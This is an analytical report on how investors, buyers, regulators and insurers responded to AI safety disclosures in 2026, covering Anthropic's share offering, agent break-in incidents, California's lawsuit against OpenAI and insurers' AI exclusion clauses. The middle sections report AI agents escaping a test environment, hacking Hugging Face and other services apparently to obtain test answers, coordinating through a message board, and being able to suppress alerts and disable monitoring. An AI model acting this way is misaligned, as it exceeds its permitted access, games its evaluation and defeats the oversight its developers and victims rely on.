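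Securities law also led Anthropic to publish information about the risk from models it uses internally, which developers report to California only in confidence. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its own models might undermine its safety research. It described this risk in general terms, without the evidence an investor would need to judge how likely it was.

### What investors and analysts looked at

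Rolfes's note of 9 June is the clearest evidence of how a professional valued Anthropic. Rolfes scored the company on its capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence from suppliers of computing power, governance, and ability to hold off competitors, but not on safety. The governance score dealt mainly with the company's legal structure and who would control it. None of the note's 14 references is a safety document. The closest is a news article with "alignment" in its headline, which Rolfes cited for a coding score.

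Rolfes also listed what would change PitchBook's view of the shares. The list included gross margins (the portion of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) above 45% or below 35%, when the company would generate cash, and a share structure that concentrated votes with the founders. It did not include a serious safety incident or a critical outside review.

In a later interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes did mention the Responsible Scaling Policy and the risk reports. Asked about models "going rogue", Rolfes called this a real investment risk, but an operational one that grows as AI agents gain access to more systems. It might lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or a loss of customers' trust. Rolfes advised investors to check the prospectus for serious safety incidents and details of governance,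 testing and monitoring.

This is the best example of an analyst citing Anthropic's safety documents, but it is weak. Rolfes cited them as evidence that the company had procedures but did not discuss their contents. When asked what would justify the valuation, Rolfes named revenue, margins, customer retention and cash. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so the interview and the note give only one analyst's view. Large funds may have read the safety documents too, but they rarely publish their reasoning.

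Rolfes also suggested watching whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its most capable models. For shareholders with this concern, the February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy could have made the shares more attractive, because a company with no firm commitment to pause seems less likely to interrupt its own growth. Investors can use a developer's disclosures to penalise it for caution as well as for carelessness.

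Reports of Anthropic's meetings with investors describe ordinary financial concerns. Preliminary meetings had begun by mid-August, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Holds Early Investor Meetings Ahead Of Potential IPO* (2026). In October the company presented its latest figures at a private meeting in San Francisco. The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that growth was still rapid but slowing, and that some attendees expected Anthropic to restrain its valuation target as a result. Wilkins (2026), in *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data*, described backers who left an investor presentation doubting that the company could reach $2 trillion.

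The effect of this financial news on Anthropic's price is fairly easy to trace. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter but a smaller increase than investors had become used to. Mowshowitz noted that the company's value implied by prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% on the news. Anthropic then proposed a valuation well below the reported $2 trillion. Other things may have contributed, but investors revised their expectations and discussed a lower price after receiving the disclosure. No similar sequence of events connects METR's reviews to the price.

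### Why shareholders can sell but hardly steer

Shareholders who became worried about safety after the listing would have little power to change what Anthropic does. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the founders can win those votes even if every other shareholder opposes them.

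The founders have this majority without owning most of the company. Inquisitr reports that they plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. That implies they together own about $140 billion in shares, or 9% of the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board through its own class of shares. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

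The trust has some powers over safety that public shareholders lack. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on AI risk. These votes are usually advisory, but a large minority in favor can embarrass managers into acting. Anthropic's founders could defeat any such proposal on their own, so a critic could only hope to embarrass the managers.

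The arrangement also protects the board if it delays a model for safety reasons, because shareholders who want faster profits could not replace most of the directors. Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on what the founders and trustees want, and public investors have almost no say in that.

Selling shares is easier, and a lower share price would cost the company something. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which Rolfes estimated in June could amount to between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. If the price fell by 10%, Anthropic would have to issue about 11% more shares to provide the same pay. It would also raise less the next time it sold stock. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic already had $131 billion available before the listing. If investors had demanded a 10% discount for danger, the offering would have raised about $8 billion less, and some of that loss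 could have fallen on existing shareholders who were also selling.

### What the price can and cannot reveal

Buyers may have paid the high price because they ignored the danger, or because they judged it small compared with the profit they expected.

The rise above the proposed range does not help to choose between these. METR's reviews and the prospectus came out before 10 November, when Anthropic set the range with its banks. If investors had already lowered their valuation of the company over safety, the banks could have allowed for that when they chose $70 to $78. The final price of $83 means that orders were stronger than the banks had expected, not that buyers had looked at the warnings and dismissed them.

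Investors also knew that growth had slowed and that the founders would control most votes, which Rolfes had listed as a reason to hold fewer shares. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, mentions growing concern about an AI bubble. The shares sold above the range even though these concerns might have lowered the price. That price doesn't show that investors ignored slower growth, which they had openly discussed, and it is no better evidence that they ignored the risk of catastrophe.

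A simple valuation formula makes the problem clearer. For a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate, it is roughly:

value = yearly cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate + yearly chance of total loss)

In June, Rolfes assumed that investors would require a return of 12% and that Anthropic's growth would eventually settle at 3%. With cash flow of $135 billion in 2030 and no risk of catastrophe, the company would be worth $1.5 trillion that year. A 1% annual risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the shareholders would reduce that value by a tenth, to $1.35 trillion. But an investor who believed in that risk and expected cash flow of $150 billion would also value the company at $1.5 trillion. Someone who sees only the price therefore cannot tell whether an investor expects lower cash flow and no catastrophe risk, or higher cash flow and some risk.

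A 10% difference in value would be hard to notice in any case. Even for the single valuation of $965 billion, Rolfes's forecast allowed for cash flow between $120 billion and $135 billion. That range changes the value by about as much as the 1% chance of disaster does.

The share price may also not reflect the worst outcomes, even if investors believe in them. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who agreed would gain no protection by buying supermarket shares instead, because those would be worthless too. Only smaller disasters that ruin Anthropic but not other companies give shareholders a financial reason to invest elsewhere.

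An investor who read the safety documents carefully might also have been reassured and paid the full price, because Anthropic and METR both thought the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. Most of the value in Rolfes's calculation comes from 2030 and later, and Anthropic can earn that money only if its models become far more capable. An investor who relied on METR's conclusion for 2026 would therefore have needed another reason to think the company would be safe in 2030.

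It seems more likely that buyers thought about lawsuits, lost customers and slower releases, as Rolfes did, and gave little weight to catastrophe. The evidence for this is one analyst's published work and a few reports of meetings, because the price is consistent with either explanation.

Once Anthropic's shares trade regularly, researchers could run a better test by calculating the shares' abnormal returns, as Hamilton did for polluters, on days when Anthropic publishes a risk report or METR publishes a critical review. They would first need nearly six months of ordinary trading for comparison, so the study could cover disclosures from about May 2027. OpenAI also filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026, and its listing would give researchers a second developer to compare.

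## How buyers and investors reacted to the 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Buyers and investors could learn about these failures from the news, without reading a safety framework. If such public failures did little harm to a developer's business, a dry risk summary would probably do even less.

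There is little evidence about how customers and investors reacted, but none of it points to a large loss of business. The most visible consequences so far have come from governments, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November.

### How the incidents became known

The best-known break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

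OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face also told the public before OpenAI did. It counted more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported, and it was unclear at first whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that the same agent had reached four other online services, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

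Other incidents took months to become public. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Also in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. The San Francisco news site Mission Local described the hijacking as previously undisclosed.

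OpenAI has since published cases itself. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 by 16 October, most from May or June.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the company's models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures within days of OpenAI's. One leading developer's admission may have made it easier for the others to admit to their own failures.

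### What regulators received

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force, and it seems to have produced no report on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the break-ins at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either.

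Arnold and Llerena explain why the threshold is hard to reach. Nobody had been hurt, so the attack could count only as models deceiving their own developer, and only if it also showed greater catastrophic risk. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, and the test was not designed to provoke that. But they may have just used every means available to finish the task, which is not clearly deception. It is also hard to argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage showed a much greater risk of mass death.

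A wider definition of an incident would not by itself have given buyers much more information. The state laws require little beyond the date of an incident and a short description, and the reports are confidential.

OpenAI had filed a serious incident report under the European rules by early September, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The report was most likely about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

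OpenAI did not file a formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, named after a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office knew about the case anyway and was in contact with OpenAI.

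By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was still covering the Commission's questions to the two companies in late November.

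| Incident | How it came out | Delay | Formal report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The victim, then OpenAI | About two weeks at most | California: not required. EU: probably |
| German website, May | Reuters | About four months | California: not covered. EU: not known |
| Medicare portal, June | Australian government learned of it in September | About three months | Not known |
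| OpenAI's 19 cases, mostly May or June | OpenAI's own publications | Up to about five months | Not known for most |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic's own publications | Not established | California: not covered. EU: not known |

Because the mandatory reports are confidential, a company may have filed one even where its filing is described as "not known". But the public learned about the incidents from victims, journalists and the developers themselves. The incidents are therefore evidence of how buyers respond to bad news, but not a test of the mandatory reports.

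### What a careful customer could find out

OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report in late August gave far more detail than a state incident report would have. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended or how well it had responded. A company deciding whether to renew a contract would want to know these things. Customers with enough bargaining power could ask OpenAI directly, but others had to rely on its own account.

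Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare suppliers. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, about four times the number of cases it had published by mid-October. The two figures may use different definitions, and some losses of control were probably trivial. Still, a buyer who compared OpenAI's 19 published cases with Anthropic's four could not tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or OpenAI had searched harder and published more of what it found.

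The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, checked OpenAI's documents against its promises. It complained in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported the group's view that this might breach SB 53 (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint shows that a missing document can be informative when a law requires a developer to keep its published commitments. But a watchdog can't cancel a large contract or raise an insurance premium, so it depends on others to act on what it finds.

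### Customers and investors

A search of news coverage for companies that paused, renegotiated or ended contracts with OpenAI after the July attack found no named example. This is weak evidence that none did, because a single search can easily miss a case and companies rarely announce that they have dropped a supplier or say why. Many business contracts also run for a year or more, so a customer who became worried in July might not act until 2027.

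Some people in the industry were alarmed. Chris Cagnazzi, chief innovation officer at Presidio, a large American seller of business technology, called the attack "extremely eye-opening" and "extremely scary". But *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported his remarks the day after OpenAI's announcement, before Presidio or its clients had had time to change what they bought. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

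Customers also had fairly good reasons to stay. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, and one of the models was not yet on sale. A bank using ChatGPT to summarise documents could reasonably conclude that the product it used had not caused the incident. The incident also harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face rather than the companies paying OpenAI.

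A customer who wanted to leave would have struggled to find a leading supplier with a clean record, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own. OpenAI said in its defence that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. If buyers think all the suppliers are about equally risky, they have little reason to switch, however worried they are. They could still use fewer agents or give them less access to their systems, which would reduce sales across the industry without favouring the more careful developers.

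Anthropic disclosed all four break-ins during the third quarter, and its accounts show that revenue still grew rapidly, so customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. Some may have bought less than they otherwise would have, which could have contributed to that quarter's slowdown in growth, but the slowdown has many other possible explanations. Anthropic may even have gained customers who were more worried about OpenAI. In November, when the break-ins were already public, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the planned range.

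OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so a researcher would have to study the companies that own part of it. 21 July is a good date for calculating their abnormal returns, because investors learned from that day's announcement whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The end of July is less useful, because OpenAI's news about the four other services and Anthropic's first disclosure came out at almost the same time.

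Even on a good date, the effect would be easy to miss. Suppose a listed company is worth $3 trillion and owns a stake in OpenAI worth $150 billion. If the attack persuaded investors that OpenAI was worth 10% less, the stake would lose $15 billion in value. That is only 0.5% of the owner's value, and shares often move that much on a day with no important news. The owner's share price could therefore stay the same even if investors had seriously lost confidence in OpenAI.

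A change in a developer's plans is stronger evidence, and OpenAI made one when it paused some internal work on its Astra model until its security controls were stronger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its stated reason was security. The delay was probably short, because OpenAI had released Astra models by mid-September, less than two months after it admitted to the attack. This suggests that a bad enough accident can temporarily interrupt a developer's work even if no customer leaves.

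OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request may be sincere, but a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company would be less likely to fall behind them than if it adopted stricter rules alone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

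The complaint's first page cites two older laws instead of SB 53: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or interfere with the community at large. The nuisance claim suits an accident whose victims had bought nothing. The state argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a developer's experiments. A customer can negotiate over safety before signing a contract, but Hugging Face had no such opportunity before OpenAI's agents attacked it.

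OpenAI's public statements about safety are central to the claim of deception. The state alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments, and that these promises misled its customers and the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The complaint's opening does not identify the documents containing these promises, but a safety framework is an obvious place for a company to make them. Even if no investor or insurer has used a framework to set a price, it can still matter in court as a record of what the company said it would do.

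The state also uses what OpenAI disclosed after the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

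The cost to OpenAI could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Each would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and give up profits from practices the state considers unlawful.

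A court order changing how OpenAI works could matter more than the fine. Developers test their models during training as well as before release, and the complaint objects to OpenAI removing safeguards at this stage. If a judge prohibited tests without safeguards until OpenAI could show that its agents would stay contained, the company might have to delay a new model even if it could easily afford the fine. Customers and investors would struggle to impose a similar condition because most of them learn about a model only when it is nearly ready to sell.

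The suit may also bring the incidents back to investors' attention. If OpenAI goes ahead with its own listing, its prospectus will have to describe any lawsuit that could seriously affect its business. Investors could factor the possible cost of a legal claim into their valuations more easily than a general warning about agents.

Other developers may start disclosing less. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting remained mostly voluntary, companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than those that did not. OpenAI's critics can fairly answer that it volunteered too little, too late. But the state is using OpenAI's own reports against it, so a rival's lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing anything similar unless the law requires every developer to.

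## Insurers excluding AI from business policies

Insurers reacted to AI more visibly than customers or investors did. In January 2026, some insurers began excluding AI losses from ordinary American business policies, and state regulators approved most of their requests. Refusing cover is one of the responses that supporters of disclosure hoped for. But the exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, and insurers seem to have written them because they knew too little about the risk, not because they found something alarming in a developer's safety documents.

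### How ordinary policies came to cover AI

A business usually buys several kinds of insurance against claims. General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance pays for clients' losses from bad work or advice. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders when someone sues them over their decisions. Many companies also have cyber insurance.

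Insurers wrote most of these policies before businesses used generative AI. The wording usually describes a kind of harm without specifying what tool caused it. General liability insurance normally pays when a customer is hurt by a shop assistant's dangerous advice, and it applies in the same way to a chatbot's advice unless a clause excludes it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026).

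Insurers therefore took on AI risks without charging for them. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lyons compares this with the discovery, about 20 years ago, that standard policies were paying for hacking losses nobody had priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

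### The exclusion clauses

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional endorsements, or additions to a policy, that exclude certain harms from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for that last category. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products a company has sold and work it has finished.

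ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This includes nearly every chatbot and AI agent. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions in insurers' filings don't distinguish between a company's own AI tools and services it buys from others. A bakery that answers customers with a vendor's chatbot could lose cover just as a company that built its own could.

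The standard exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and their clients will probably argue over what those words cover. Suppose an engineer uses AI to help design a ladder and misses a flaw when checking the result, and the ladder collapses and injures someone. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, while the manufacturer could blame the engineer for missing the flaw.

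Executives at Marsh, a large insurance broker, raised this problem in October. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, thought it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. John Doyle, the chief executive, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopted broad exclusions. Marsh arranges cover for businesses, so it has a commercial reason to oppose such exclusions, but the ladder example suggests that separating the causes is difficult.

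Some insurers have written broader clauses of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. CSIS points out that this wording lets the insurer invoke the exclusion even if a claimant only alleges that AI was involved. Other insurers cover AI losses only up to a sub-limit, a small part of the policy's overall limit.

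### A chatbot's bad advice, before and after

In a hypothetical case, a hardware retailer's website chatbot tells a customer that an outdoor gas heater is safe to use in a closed garage. The fumes poison the customer, who sues. The retailer spends $100,000 on lawyers and owes $400,000 in damages. It has a general liability policy with a $1 million limit and pays the first $10,000 of any claim itself.

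Under a silent policy, the insurer would normally pay the other $490,000. If the retailer had renewed with CG 40 47 attached, it would pay the full $500,000 because the customer's bodily injury arose out of generative AI, unless it could recover some of the money from the chatbot's supplier. With only CG 40 48 attached, the insurer would still pay for the injury, but it would not pay if the chatbot had instead defamed a competitor.

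The exclusion would make less difference to purely financial losses, which general liability insurance does not usually cover. For example, an error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars but did not hurt anyone or damage any property. A company that wants protection from such losses has to rely on its professional liability policy, and insurers are also seeking to exclude AI from those policies.

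### From a filed option to a clause in force

An insurer in the regulated market files a clause with the state and, once the state allows it, can add it when a client renews, usually once a year. A business that renewed in March 2026, a month before its insurer received approval, might keep its silent cover until March 2027.

On 23 April 2026 The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the groups that applied, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

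The 80% figure is a share of requests, not of insurers or policies. One insurance group can file the same clause through several subsidiaries in dozens of states. Insurers may also choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

| Stage | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurers ask to use an exclusion | More than 60 insurers filed during the year |
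| States approve it | More than 80% of large insurers' requests, as reported in April |
| Insurers add it to policies | Some did from January, but nobody has published a count |
| Insurers refuse claims because of it | No published figures; Marsh reported very few AI claims of any kind |

Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's endorsements at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reported filings of AI exclusions in every state except Minnesota. It warned that any policy renewed since August 2025 might contain one. Its data left out most of the unregulated market, where exclusions are probably more common.

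Even so, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to a think tank's report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Most likely, at the end of 2026 many insurers are allowed to exclude AI, some do, and a large share of businesses still have silent cover.

CSIS also illustrates insurers' withdrawal with a chart of existing cover, but the chart is adapted from a 2023 document by the broker Aon, so it cannot show what insurers did in 2026. It lists 14 kinds of AI loss under eight kinds of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these gaps have little to do with AI. For example, an employment policy would not normally cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

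Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that a broad AI exclusion could make a policy hard to sell now that so many businesses use AI. Some insurers might prefer to charge more for the risk. McMullin still expected insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly in most kinds of insurance. Competition discourages exclusions in cyber insurance, where prices worldwide fell for the thirteenth quarter in a row, according to Marsh figures cited in Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

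### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are insurance chief executives, applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025).

| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment for generative AI |
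|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a reasonably predictable pattern | Hard to judge when nobody systematically checks the output |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | One failure could disrupt many services or persist for a long time |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Damage and fines could be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the risk | Little data now, but enough likely in the medium term |
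| Information asymmetry | The client doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check clients' AI and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and clients can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which is hardest on small companies |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
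| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues single out the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as problems for insurers trying to calculate a price. They call their ratings subjective and intend them as a starting point for discussion, so the table is better read as a list of obstacles than as proof that nobody can insure AI.

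CSIS shows how hard it is to estimate an average loss by citing cases that range from Air Canada's $812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content, but Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books, and a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, also on the list, was a fraud in which criminals imitated its executives. Insurers would find these kinds of loss somewhat easier to price if they separated them, though they would still have few past claims to work from.

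Information asymmetry causes two problems. Insured clients may take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and clients with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy, which they call adverse selection. Jia and colleagues found a hint of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. An insurer that charged everyone the same premium could therefore attract too many risky clients, and would lose money unless it raised the price.

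Underwriters often don't know whether a client uses AI. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market. The survey's organisers concluded that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that underwriters collected little information about clients' use of AI. As with cyber insurance, longer questionnaires would help little unless underwriters could check the answers.

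### One fault and thousands of claims

The maximum possible loss is especially hard to limit because many companies use the same few models. Insurance normally works by pooling mostly unrelated risks. A fire at one warehouse doesn't make a fire in another city more likely, so an insurer that covers thousands of warehouses can predict its total losses fairly well.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance every year of an AI accident costing $1 million. It should expect 100 claims, or $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the usual variation around that figure (the standard deviation) is:

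variation = loss per claim × √[number of clients × chance of loss × (1 − chance of loss)]

This comes to about $10 million. An insurer with $130 million available could pay its claims in nearly every year.

Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same model, and the danger is a hidden fault in it. Each client still has a 1% chance of an accident, but either they all have one or none of them does. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other year.

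The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must have enough money to survive the bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. If they want 10% a year, the insurer must charge each client about $10,300 for the independent accidents and about $109,000 for the shared fault, before its running costs. Most clients would refuse to pay more than ten times their average loss, so the insurer would probably stop offering the cover.

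Real losses would fall between these cases, since companies use a model for different purposes and some check its answers. But even a fault that harmed one client in twenty would produce 500 claims at once, five times the number in an ordinary year. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover very large losses, would help less than usual, because the reinsurer's other clients may also insure users of the same model.

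Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS compares this risk to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to widely used security software disabled computers at many companies at once. No AI model has yet caused insured losses on that scale. Doyle said in October that Marsh was still trying to understand how AI risks add up across clients.

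An insurer can limit this risk without excluding AI entirely. It could cap what it pays for all claims from one fault, or insure fewer users of any one model. Both methods require it to know which models its clients use, whereas an exclusion does not.

### Whether insurers used developers' disclosures

None of the insurers cited a developer's safety framework, transparency report or incident report when publicly explaining the exclusions. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and expected claims to become more likely over time. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, said in October that AI liability was a growing exposure that insurers had "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date". He expected a mix of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies. He also expected certification standards,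 covering how businesses use and manage AI, to help underwriters tell clients apart.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the new laws prompted the exclusions. ISO published its wording in 2025, and the Financial Times reported on Berkley's clause that November. California's disclosure law took effect only in January 2026, the same month as ISO's exclusions. Insurers could already read the frameworks that developers published voluntarily, but the standard exclusion treats every developer's model alike. An insurer that found one developer more careful than another after comparing their frameworks would have had a reason to write a narrower clause.

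Michelle Worrall of Resilience, which sells cyber insurance, told Claims Journal that many insurers had "really tapped their brakes" since the July attack on Hugging Face, and that she expected AI clauses to keep changing. This is the clearest sign of underwriters reacting to a particular AI incident. But Worrall said the industry was aware of the danger "just from reading the news", and did not name an insurer or describe a changed price. The first exclusions also came several months before the attack.

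Better disclosures by developers would give insurers only part of the information they need. In the heater example, the underwriter would want to know whether the retailer had tested the chatbot, limited the topics it could discuss and assigned someone to review its answers. OpenAI or Anthropic could not put this in a safety framework, because each customer makes these choices separately. A transparency report could help a little by stating a model's intended uses, since an insurer could then ask whether the client was using it for something else.

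Information from developers would be more useful for estimating correlated losses, because a fault in a model could affect everyone who uses it. But the published frameworks focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks, and a fault that makes a model give thousands of customers bad safety advice might never meet the legal definition of an incident. California's pooled summary of incidents, which will not name developers, would not help either.

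### Whether exclusions will slow adoption

CSIS predicts that American businesses will "undoubtedly" adopt AI more slowly if insurers exclude it, and argues that many will treat an activity they can't insure almost as if it were illegal. It cites the example of 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off access to insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most major ports required that insurance, so shipowners stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. Many business customers also refuse to work with suppliers without proof of insurance.

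The comparison with tankers overstates the likely effect, because ports turned away uninsured ships, while American businesses can generally use AI without insuring it. A retailer whose policy excludes AI can still show customers a general liability policy, and they may not read the endorsements. ISO's exclusions also apply only to certain kinds of harm. A company that uses AI to summarise meetings is unlikely to injure anyone by doing so, so the exclusions give it little reason to stop.

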